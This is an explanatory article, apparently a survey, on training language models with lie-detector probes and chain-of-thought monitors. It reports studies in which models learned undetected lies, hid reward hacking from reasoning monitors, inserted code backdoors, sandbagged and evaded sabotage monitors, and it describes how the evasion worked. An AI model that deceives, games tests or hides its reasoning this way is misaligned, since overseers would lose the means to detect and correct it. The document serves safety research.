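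The earlier formula for the ideal policy shows why β matters so much. In the example given with it, where a lie earns 1 point more than the truth and the reference model tells one lie for every thousand truths, setting β to 0.1 would make the ideal policy lie in 96% of its answers. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal policy, but a modest change in β can determine whether a small preference for lies stays harmless.

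With the detector that caught about 91% of lies, changing β had much less effect. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model hadn't learned from the few missed lies in the data, so producing similar lies would have earned the policy little extra reward. In DPO experiments with a detector of similar accuracy, fewer than 10% of answers were deceptive even when β was very small.

The penalty can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has. Here the reference model rarely lied. The original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, but mostly in scenarios where outsiders had forced the assistant to lie or where the lie was harmless. Cundy and Gleave warn that their results might differ for a model that had not already been trained for honesty.

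### Catching the evasive answers afterwards

For the three policies in the table, Cundy and Gleave also compared the detector's scores on new answers to 100 prompts with its scores on the truthful and deceptive answers in the dataset. Answers from the GRPO policy that lied 8% of the time received scores very similar to those of the dataset's truthful answers.

Almost all the answers from the policy that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored much higher than truthful answers do. A developer who lowered the threshold after training could still flag many of them, but would also get more false alarms. The labels gave the policy no incentive to lower its scores further once they were below the training threshold, which may be why so many of its lies still scored higher than truthful answers.

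This would be a useful check as long as developers didn't train on it. If they lowered the threshold and then used the detector to label another round of training, the new labels would reward lies that scored below the new threshold. The lower threshold also relies on the same probe, so it can't catch lies that the probe scores very low. The half-true answer about the museum display, which scored two in a million, would pass at almost any threshold a developer could use.

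Lowering the threshold was less promising for the DPO policy. Its answers also had elevated scores, but 85% were truthful, so a lower threshold would have produced many false alarms.

### Four recommendations and their costs

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, preferring off-policy algorithms, and keeping a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted honest model. They also recommend held-out monitoring to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector used in labelling.

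The recommendation to use off-policy training is probably the hardest to follow, because on-policy algorithms generally produce better models and developers would give up some capability for safety. Cundy and Gleave also question whether strong KL penalties are practical for the most advanced models, since developers of reasoning models use smaller and smaller values of β.

Cundy and Gleave expect the same three factors to matter on other data, but they think the point at which GRPO starts to produce deceptive models will depend on the dataset. The 90% figure should therefore not be treated as a general safety threshold either.

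The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They used a single dataset and a fixed rule instead of real labellers, who would have varied tastes and make different mistakes. The detector's training examples came from the same collection as the data it later labelled, which made lies easier to detect. DolusChat also doesn't measure how good an answer is apart from its honesty, so the experiment leaves out the main reason to use cheap labellers, which is that they can tell a helpful honest answer from a useless one.

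The effect of model size was also unclear. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all became mostly honest when trained with very accurate detectors, but otherwise the results varied too much to show a trend. Larger models could make the problem easier or harder. Their activations separate lies from truthful answers more cleanly, which helps the detector. But a larger reward model needs fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

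### Models up to 405 billion parameters

The follow-up study examined the effect of model size, using five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 32 billion. Because the same value of β lets models of different sizes move different distances from their reference models, the team adjusted β during training to hold each policy at the same KL divergence. They trained the models with an on-policy algorithm closely related to GRPO.

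Larger models were more honest. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decrease was statistically significant for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. For Qwen, it was significant when the detector caught 90% or 99% of lies, but not when it caught 70% or fewer.

The detector caught 99% of lies in the data, yet 14 to 34% of answers were undetected lies, partly because the team always counted undetected lies with a stricter threshold of 0.999. This threshold misses more lies than the one used in training, so some answers counted as undetected lies would have set off the training detector. The judge also classified omissions of important details as deception. It agreed with human labels 86% of the time, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, and the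 figure for the largest model comes from a single training run.

Deception that existed before reinforcement learning began is another part of the explanation. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* compares two possible causes of a policy's undetected lies: how often the reward model prefers an undetected lie to an honest answer, and how often the reference model already told such lies. Both predicted the final result, and in 12 of 14 groups of experiments the team found no significant difference in size between the two effects. For the larger models, training with an accurate detector reduced undetected deception to below the reference model's level.

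At true positive rates of 80% or lower, larger reward models more strongly preferred undetected lies, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. The policies still became more honest with size, which the team attributes partly to larger reference models lying less to begin with. If so, the trend depends on starting from an honest model and might not hold for one that was already deceptive. The analysis is observational, and the team acknowledges that some third factor related to size could be affecting both causes.

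The team also retrained the probe on the activations of the trained policies, and the rates of undetected deception hardly changed. So a new probe trained on the policy's own activations would not have caught significantly more of the lies that the original model's probe missed.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

The follow-up also tested what happens when the detector learns from different data than it later has to label. The team trained detectors on two other datasets, MASK, which puts models under pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple statements, and applied them to DolusChat. With thresholds set to catch the same share of lies, these detectors produced policies about as honest as before. But they flagged far more honest answers. FAR.AI's summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives the false positive rates at a true positive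 rate of 90%:

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43 to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not tested |

Every false alarm sends an honest answer to an expensive labeller. At Qwen's false alarm rates, the developer would pay to review around half of all honest answers, which defeats the purpose of having a detector.

A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on other models' answers but had to label answers written by the policy's own base model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector set to a high true positive rate flagged more than half of all truthful answers. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely solved this. However, the team obtained the lies in those answers mostly by instructing the model to deceive, so they may differ from lies a model would learn to tell during reinforcement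 learning.

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version of the procedure, stops using the expensive labellers once the detector is ready. It gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if the answer is true. With 60,000 lies and 60,000 honest answers, a detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers would save 48,600 of the labellers' reviews.

A policy may learn about the detector from its false alarms. If the detector catches every lie but also flags many honest answers, the best policy tells the truth in whatever way avoids being flagged, so training rewards evasion even though it never rewards lying. In the original experiments with SOLiD-Defer, deception increased again at true positive rates between 90 and 100%, and one policy trained at 95% lied much more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false alarms may have been the cause, but they treat these results as preliminary.

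The follow-up didn't find this increase. Undetected deception was roughly 10 to 20% under both SOLiD-Defer and the full procedure when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. Performance held up even with a detector trained on MASK that flagged up to half of honest answers. FAR.AI is more cautious in its summary, saying the two procedures perform alike only while false alarms are rare. The experiments may not have trained the policies long or hard enough for evasion to become worthwhile.

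The team held the policies to a KL divergence of 0.15, about twice the figure for the final reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3, an open model. They acknowledge that very aggressive training might go beyond that. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

FAR.AI describes the DolusChat setting as somewhat contrived because every lie contradicts information in the conversation. An ordinary language model reading the conversation could easily spot these lies and would do better than a probe. Probes should be most useful for lies about information that only the lying model has, but such lies are much harder to label, and neither study tested them.

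## Probe scores as reward, and the dispute over training on internals

In the FAR.AI experiments, the lie detector affected training only through the labels it helped to produce. A more direct method runs a probe on every new answer and makes its score part of the reward. Researchers have used this method to reduce flattery and invented facts in language models. It became disputed in 2026 because critics want to keep such probes out of training and use them as an independent test of the finished model.

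### A penalty for flattery

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models can encourage this tendency. Papadatos and Freedman expected a reward model to represent internally whether an answer is sycophantic, even if it scores sycophantic answers highly. They therefore trained a probe on the activations of the reward model, which scores the answers, rather than on those of the model that writes them.

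The researchers used about 400 labelled examples to build a single-layer probe, keeping a fifth of them for testing. The first examples were survey questions on which the user had stated an opinion, and agreeing counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these penalised all agreement, including agreement with plain facts. So the researchers added questions in which the user says whether a film review is positive or negative, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. Two more sets contained free-form answers, including comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The final probe reads the reward model's sixteenth layer and classifies 94% of the test examples correctly.

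The probe's score S is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. The modified reward is

R̂ = R − λ · S

where R is the original reward. They chose λ so that, across 32 comments on the same poem, λ · S typically varies three quarters as much as R does. The original reward therefore still has more influence on which comment wins.

Papadatos and Freedman used this reward for *best-of-N* selection rather than to train a policy. A language model writes N answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. They used values of N up to 32. This applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, because the system can only select answers that the model already writes. If the model writes a certain answer with probability p, best-of-N selects it with probability at most N · p. For example, if one in a million of the model's answers is a flattering comment that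 escapes the probe, best-of-32 selects such a comment at most 32 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes rewarded comments more common. Best-of-N also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its representations can't shift.

To measure the effect, they had the language model OpenChat-3.5 comment on 300 poems under three conditions: the user gave no opinion, claimed to like the poem, or claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The *positivity gap* is the share of poems that got a more positive comment when the user claimed to like them than when the user gave no opinion, minus the share that did when the user claimed to dislike them. For Starling-LM, another model they measured, the shares were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 percentage points.

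When comments were selected by the original reward of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap widened as N increased. With the sycophancy penalty, it narrowed. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further.

A lower probe score would have been weak evidence, since the selection favours low scores by design. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence because GPT-4 read only the comments, but they were noisy. In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its answer in 17.5% of comparisons when the two comments swapped places, so Papadatos and Freedman asked for each judgement in both orders and averaged the results.

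The gap also measures only whether the comments depend on the user's opinion, so a model that praised every poem equally would have a gap of zero. In the probe's training examples about poems, the comment labelled non-sycophantic was always the more neutral one, so some of the improvement may have come from blander comments. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on answer quality to future research.

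### Rewards for correcting hallucinations

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, used probe scores as a reward in reinforcement learning to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a language model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, for 360 steps.

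Their system uses four probes. One finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is a hallucination. When that probability is high enough, the system opens a separate context and prompts the policy to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The third probe scores retractions and the fourth scores corrections. All four were trained on labels written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that checked the facts by searching the web. The probes cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate conservatively that using Gemini itself as the reward would have cost $344,000 for the first 300 steps.

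The reward for each retraction or correction is

reward = legibility × substance × probe score

The original Gemma model reads the text and judges how legible it is and whether it stays on topic. Because the terms are multiplied, garbled text earns little even if the probe gives it a high score. As in the FAR.AI experiment, the third and fourth probes read a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the policy's text.

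A policy gains much less from falsehood under this reward than in the FAR.AI experiment, where an undetected lie earned twice as much as the truth. Here, a hallucination that the second probe misses earns nothing, because the system never prompts the policy about it. If the probe flags it, a policy that can't supply the right answer could invent a correction that the fourth probe might score highly, but it can also earn a reward honestly by retracting the claim. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can teach a model to correct itself, but it provides weaker evidence about what happens when the rest of the reward favours deception.

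Hallucinations fell by 58% when the full system was running and the probes chose the best of 32 possible corrections each time. Of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the trained policy avoids about 10 on its own. Inserting corrections into an answer as the model writes it prevents about 35 more, since later claims no longer build on earlier errors. The corrections themselves fix a net 13 more.

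Much of this reduction doesn't depend on training with the probes' scores. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web summary of the paper, reports that inserting the untrained model's corrections into the running answer prevents 24.9% of hallucinations through their effect on later claims. The untrained model's overall reduction is comparable to the 31% that the trained policy achieves when its corrections are kept out of the answer.

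The 10% reduction is small, but it's the most informative part of the result. The system rewarded only retractions and corrections, so no probe scored the policy's original answers during training, yet those answers became more accurate.

### Checks for evasion

Gemini graded the final results, again with web search, and the share of hallucinations that the policy successfully corrected or retracted rose during training. So the evidence of improvement doesn't depend on the probes' own scores. But Gemini also wrote the labels used to train the probes, with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes may learn to reward it, the policy may learn to make it, and Gemini will then accept it in the final evaluation. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking many of the labels by hand.

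The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't reduce its hallucinations by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons of the two models' answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The largest drop was 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Prasad and colleagues ran the two reward probes on the trained policy's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, to check whether training had changed the representations that the probes read. When they used these scores to choose the best of 32 corrections, Gemini judged about as many of those chosen successful as it had with the frozen copy's scores. This result, from a single training run, suggests that the policy's representations hadn't changed enough to disrupt the probes' rankings. The test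 can't detect text that the probes wrongly score highly on both networks, because that requires an outside check such as Gemini's.

Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't establish this, because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, so changing the policy's own representations couldn't have increased the reward. A fair comparison would repeat the training with the probes reading the live policy. Goodfire also says the frozen copy stops gradients from flowing through the probes, but policy-gradient training doesn't send gradients through them anyway. The copy helps mainly by protecting the reward from drift.

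Prasad and colleagues are more cautious. They found that the policy learned the intended behaviour more easily than it learned to evade the probes, but they think it plausible that further optimisation would change this.

One comparison supports the original hope that a model's activations contain information its answers don't. Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10, then picked the best of 256 corrections using either these grades or the probes' scores. The probes' picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma was only given a prompt, so the extra training may account for part of the difference.

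### Accurate probes that make bad rewards

An accurate probe can still make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained small language models on an arithmetic game whose solutions a program can check. A linear probe could identify the correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added its score to the reward, the models' performance collapsed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a milder failure in robotics. Its reward came from internal features of a robot's control network that had been associated with success in a small pilot. Selecting actions by these features greatly increased the reward but didn't make the robot succeed more often.

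Both cases show why a rising probe score isn't evidence that the training worked, though neither involves deception. The researchers could see the failure immediately because the outcomes of these tasks, unlike hallucinations, could be measured easily and exactly.

Gupta and Jenner, in *RL-Obfuscation*, tested evasion directly by rewarding language models for harmful text that a probe failed to flag. The models learned to produce it. When they ran the same text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the effect remained, so that part came from changed activations and the rest from different wording. Probes that judged each word separately were vulnerable, while those that took the highest score in the text or used an attention mechanism held up. Goodfire's probes also use attention, but the larger difference from Goodfire's work may be the task, since Gupta and Jenner's reward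 left the models no honest way to score well.

### The case for keeping a test in reserve

In February 2026, Goodfire published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, about using interpretability to control what models learn. Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether this was "the most forbidden technique". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had popularised the phrase as a warning that optimising against an interpretability tool will eventually ruin the tool.

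The critics argue that because developers already train on behaviour, good behaviour can't distinguish an honest model from one that has learned what testers want to see. A probe can help tell the two apart if no one has trained the model against it. Once developers use that probe in training, either kind of model could produce a reassuring reading. Machine learning researchers keep a *test set* of examples out of training for a similar reason, since a model's score on examples it has learned from is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

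Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's normal training would produce 200 deceptive models in every 1,000, and that an audit with a probe would catch 90% of them. Suppose also that using the probe in training would halve the number of deceptive models, but that most of the remaining ones would evade it.

| Use of probes | Deceptive models per 1,000 | Share the audit catches | Deceptive models that pass |
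|---|---|---|---|
| One probe, used only in the audit | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| The same probe in training and the audit | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| One probe in training, an independent one in the audit | 100 | 90% | 10 |

In the second row, training on the probe makes deception rarer but quadruples the number of deceptive models that pass. It would improve on the first row only if the audit still caught more than 80% of the deceptive models after training. In the third row, training on the probe is clearly worthwhile. Much of the dispute is about whether the third row is realistic.

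### The replies

Goodfire's essay acknowledges the tension and proposes something like the third row. Tools used in training run constantly, so they have to use little compute, while a final audit can use slower, more thorough ones. Developers might therefore train with *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many features, and keep other tools for testing, such as language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

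In its essay, Goodfire says this plan is limited because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. Training that made the assumption false could break several tools at once. Goodfire describes all the possible solutions as hypothetical and calls for extensive testing before anyone uses them on frontier models, the most capable of their time.

It also argues that much depends on how developers use the tools. In its example, developers train a model on texts that explain mathematics in pirate slang, but want it to learn only the mathematics. Blocking the known "pirate" direction in the model's activations fails, because training on the texts still rewards pirate talk and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire wants methods that don't work against what the model learns from the data, and cites its hallucination work as an example.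 One reply to Benson was that this makes a difference only if developers can correctly interpret every component of what the model learns, since the pressure will otherwise move into the components they don't understand.

Other defenders see no clear reason to treat internals differently from behaviour. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and developers already accept this when they train on behaviour. Two models may also give the same good answer, one because the answer is true and the other because it has recognised a test. A reward based on internals might be able to favour the first, which is hard to do from behaviour alone. These defenders also doubt that training on internals would yet sacrifice much ability to detect lies, because they know of no lie detector that developers could rely on in an audit.

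A narrower rule would meet many of the critics' concerns. Developers could train on some measures if they kept others in reserve and knew how closely the two sets were related. But probes can be related in more than one way, since they may miss the same lies from the start or fail together once training has optimised against one of them.

### Questions that experiments can answer

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI study whose authors include Cundy and Gleave, provides the most relevant evidence so far. In one of its tasks, a model must write a short program and can see the test that will grade the program. The model can cheat by writing code that just returns the expected answer, and a penalty on length makes cheating the best strategy.

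Ordinary training on this task made general deception probes less accurate, even with no probe in the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the chance of a probe scoring a random deceptive answer above a random honest one fell from about 99% to between 38% and 66%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The models also became more likely to call this kind of cheating acceptable, so they may have come to represent it as honest. A new probe trained on examples from the task still separated cheating from honest code perfectly.

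This weakens the case for a strict ban, because keeping a probe out of training did not keep it accurate. It also supports training a new probe for the audit, at least where developers can recognise cheating well enough to label examples. Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not make the drift worse.

The penalty sometimes produced evasive text. Some policies presented their cheating as a sensible engineering decision, and others hid it among irrelevant words. The probe missed these answers even when applied to the original model. When the probe and KL penalties were both large enough, the policies became honest in all four models tested, and they passed the tests as often as policies with no incentive to cheat.

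Critics reply that these training runs were short, and that a longer run is more likely to produce a rare lie that the probe misses, which training can then reinforce. On this view, leaving the probe out of the gradient slows evasion but doesn't prevent it. Defenders answer that the model will usually learn honesty first if honest answers also earn a high reward, so the probe only has to be harder to fool than honesty is to learn.

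Researchers also disagree about refitting the probe during training, which a commenter on Byrnes's proposal had recommended. Some who favour the research consider refitting more dangerous than keeping the probe fixed, because it could lead the model to develop representations that no probe can read. After training against a fixed probe, developers may still be able to fit a new one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that refitting made little difference to whether policies became honest, though a longer run could give a different result.

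It is also unclear whether evasion spreads from one probe to others. One critic of the method suspects that it spreads more under reinforcement learning than when gradients are sent through the probe, because gradients would teach the model to defeat that particular probe, while reinforcement learning might teach it more general ways to avoid suspicion. Experiments could test this by training a model against one probe and then trying many others on it.

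### Who would use it, and for whom

Some critics accept such experiments but object to the prospect of Goodfire helping frontier AI companies train on internals for money, because that training might ruin interpretability tools before anyone has a replacement. One critic couldn't see how else investors expected Goodfire to make more than $1.2 billion in future profits.

In the online discussion, McGrath replied that he didn't expect frontier developers to use the company's techniques in training. He also confirmed an outside researcher's understanding that the essay described a promising research direction rather than the company's main business, and that the company's known customer work had not involved training on internals. The critic who had asked about investors found this somewhat reassuring but still wanted to know how the company would make money.

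They also disagreed about how soon frontier developers could adopt the method. Defenders of the research thought that adding probes to these companies' complicated training systems would be enough trouble to deter them unless the gains were large. Others replied that a competent engineer could do it in a few days. A standard reward model already resembles a probe, since it computes its score with a linear layer on a language model's final activations.

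Goodfire has since begun selling access to Silico, a research platform it built for its own use, for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Silico's announcement included a reproduction of the hallucination experiment, so paying customers can see how to use probe scores as rewards. This doesn't mean that any frontier developer uses them this way. One participant in the debate proposed that developers who do should run their evaluations on the version of the model from before this training, and make that version as widely available as the new one.

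## Penalising a model's written reasoning: OpenAI's experiment

A *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers or acts. Another language model can read this text, called the *chain of thought*, for signs of cheating, without a probe. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training also penalises the model for showing those signs. Working at OpenAI, they used one of the company's own reasoning models, which makes this the closest test so far at a leading laboratory.

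### Cheating on coding tasks

The model worked on programming tasks and earned reward when its code passed *unit tests*, short automatic checks that a program behaves as it should. The tests had gaps, so the model could sometimes make them pass without writing the code the task asked for. Earning reward without doing the task is called *reward hacking*.

A second language model served as the monitor, reading the chain of thought and judging whether the first model was trying to cheat. At first, its verdict had no effect on the reward. The first model often wrote openly that it planned to cheat, and reading this text exposed far more cheating than reading its actions alone. OpenAI made the same claim about later models in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, but worried that the advantage might not survive changes in training.

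In another run, Baker and colleagues lowered the reward whenever the monitor found evidence of cheating. A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan, so the monitor missed most of the cheating it would have caught before. A developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had nearly stopped.

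The reward in that run had roughly this form:

reward = T(a) − λ · M(c)

Here a is the model's actions, and T(a) is 1 if the tests pass. M(c) is 1 if the monitor finds evidence of cheating in the chain of thought c, and λ is the size of the penalty. As an invented example, suppose λ is 1, an honest attempt at a hard task passes one time in five, and cheating always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
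|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and doesn't write about it | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more than open cheating, which may be why the early results looked good. But cheating without mentioning it still earns the most. A larger λ wouldn't help, because the penalty applies only when the model admits to cheating, so it lowers only the middle row.

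### How far the comparison with activations holds

The experiment supports the general worry about reporters, because the policy's written reasoning was informative while researchers only observed it and became much less informative once the policy could earn more reward by changing it. The monitor was a separate model, so training the policy could not change how the monitor judged a given text. The policy evaded the monitor entirely through what it wrote, which is also how lies got past FAR.AI's fixed lie detector.

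The comparison between the monitor and a probe is weaker on how easily training can change the signal each one reads. A model generates its reasoning word by word, so a penalty on the chain of thought acts directly on the text the monitor reads, whereas policy-gradient training changes activations only as a side effect. A probe would therefore probably fail more slowly than the monitor did under the same kind of training, but the experiment provides little evidence about training that sends gradients through the probe.

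A monitor also has access only to what the model writes down, whereas a reporter might detect what the model leaves out. When OpenAI's model stopped writing about its cheating, its activations may still have encoded that the code was a cheat. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show that a reporter would have failed too.

A model can't freely leave things out of its written reasoning if it needs the text in order to think. Today's standard architectures do need it for long sequences of reasoning, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. But the brief warns that monitoring will miss harm that takes little reasoning, and getting past a weak unit test may well take little.

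### The case for training on reasoning monitors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that collects arguments on both sides, tentatively favours training on some monitors. One of its reasons concerns the design of OpenAI's experiment, in which the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its code edits or commands. Baker and colleagues chose this design to isolate the pressure on the reasoning, and acknowledged that a monitor would more naturally see everything. Josh Levy, commenting on their work, argued that the choice made concealment the easiest option, because the model had to clean up only its reasoning and could still carry out the hack where the monitor couldn't see it.

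If the monitor also reads the actions and catches a share s of the unmentioned cheats, those cheats earn 1 − s on average. With the table's numbers, honesty then earns more on the hard task once s passes 80%. On an easier task, where honest attempts succeed nine times in ten, catching just over 10% is enough. Levy's point is therefore stronger for tasks the model could have done properly than for tasks near the limit of its ability, where the incentive to cheat is also greatest.

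An Anthropic experiment described in the essay supports using more than one monitor. The company trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors into code without getting caught. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise more sophisticated backdoors. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When training included both monitors, the model could no longer use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor. This is encouraging, but one model's failure to get past both monitors doesn't prove that it can't be done, and Sonnet 3.7 is far less capable than current models.

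The effect may also depend on what the monitor rewards. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues split the reward into one part that depends on the final output and another that depends on the chain of thought. The two parts are *in conflict* when the second penalises reasoning that helps the model score well on the first. This was the case in OpenAI's experiment, where planning a hack helped the model pass the tests but reduced the reward when the monitor read the plan. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting rewards would make reasoning less informative, unrelated rewards would not change how informative it was, and rewards that favoured the same reasoning would make it more informative. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make the reasoning harder to monitor, and were also difficult for models to optimise.

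On this account, rewarding clear, readable reasoning is much less risky than penalising reasoning that reveals a hack. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects instead to mixing rewards for the reasoning process with rewards for outcomes. He considers it fairly safe to reward only the process, and thinks that rewarding only outcomes produces plenty of cheating but leaves it visible. He also expects process-only training to produce less capable models, so developers have a commercial reason to mix the two.

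Developers could also respond to a detected hack without penalising the episode. The essay suggests having a language model describe what went wrong, extracting a general principle, and teaching the model to reason about that principle. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* works similarly. It first trains a model to imitate reasoning that refers to written safety rules, then uses reinforcement learning with a judge that, in the original version, doesn't see the reasoning. Imitation gives the model less opportunity to discover which omissions increase its reward. The essay describes its own case for this as vague, and nobody has shown that the method avoids hidden misbehaviour altogether.

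Matt MacDermott offers a different use for a monitor, which is to reject finished models. He imagines a list of training methods of which nine in ten produce misaligned models, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Suppose it is easy for training to get around the test. Adding the test to the reward then leaves the chance of an aligned model at about 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another method, the chance that the first one to pass is aligned is

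(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Retrying doesn't lower this figure as long as each attempt is a new draw from the list. A developer who kept adjusting one method until its model passed would again be optimising against the test, though more slowly. And half of the accepted models would still be misaligned.

Even the essay recommends keeping some monitors out of training, because of the held-out-test objection. Bronson Schoen, whom it quotes, adds that developers who train on outputs can still examine the reasoning that came before them, and those who train on the reasoning can still examine the activations, but those who train on the activations have nothing earlier to examine. He also doubts that companies will check whether a technique causes concealment. In his experience, they assume a useful technique is harmless until someone shows otherwise, which he considers backwards.

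### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI now recommends leaving a model's step-by-step reasoning out of the reward. On 28 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving its agents, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for reinforcement learning. They include hiding the reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The Frontier Model Forum had proposed a softer version in January, that developers should prefer, other things equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice".

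Reward can still affect a model's reasoning under this rule. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training on outputs alone can make reasoning less informative, and introduces a mitigation for each. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, innocent-looking reasoning may make an innocent-looking answer more likely. When that answer earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

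Companies have also broken the rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its graders had seen the reasoning during training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the consequences but gave an example of damage that could escape notice. One affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those, or 15 in every million of all training episodes, and got a lower reward each time, it might learn to stop mentioning such goals. The rest of its reasoning and its overall monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer added that OpenAI may already know this didn't happen, if its staff or its models had read enough of the episodes.

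Anthropic has also exposed its models' reasoning to the training signal more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists technical errors that caused this for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reasoning of the earlier Opus 4 was exposed too, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

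### Reasoning that monitors can read less well

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from tests where researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

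Models' control over their written reasoning increased abruptly. In March, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which treated this difficulty as a safeguard. The Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that by September, on tests that asked models to alter their reasoning in specified ways, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Those figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments). Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

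OpenAI's overview gives no cause for the decline and doesn't mention any reward on the reasoning. A later company study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), points to more general causes. It found that models reason better without writing anything down when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The March study, however, had found that one common type of reinforcement learning cut this control more than tenfold, as reported in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect monitorability to fall as models become more intelligent.

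If they are right, a developer can follow the rule about graders and still lose the signal. Leaving a monitor out of training removes the incentive to defeat it, but other kinds of progress can still make it less reliable. FAR.AI's general deception probes likewise became less accurate on a coding task, even when the reward included no probe.

Architecture is the most contested of these causes. Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which run their activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until reasoning became completely opaque. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

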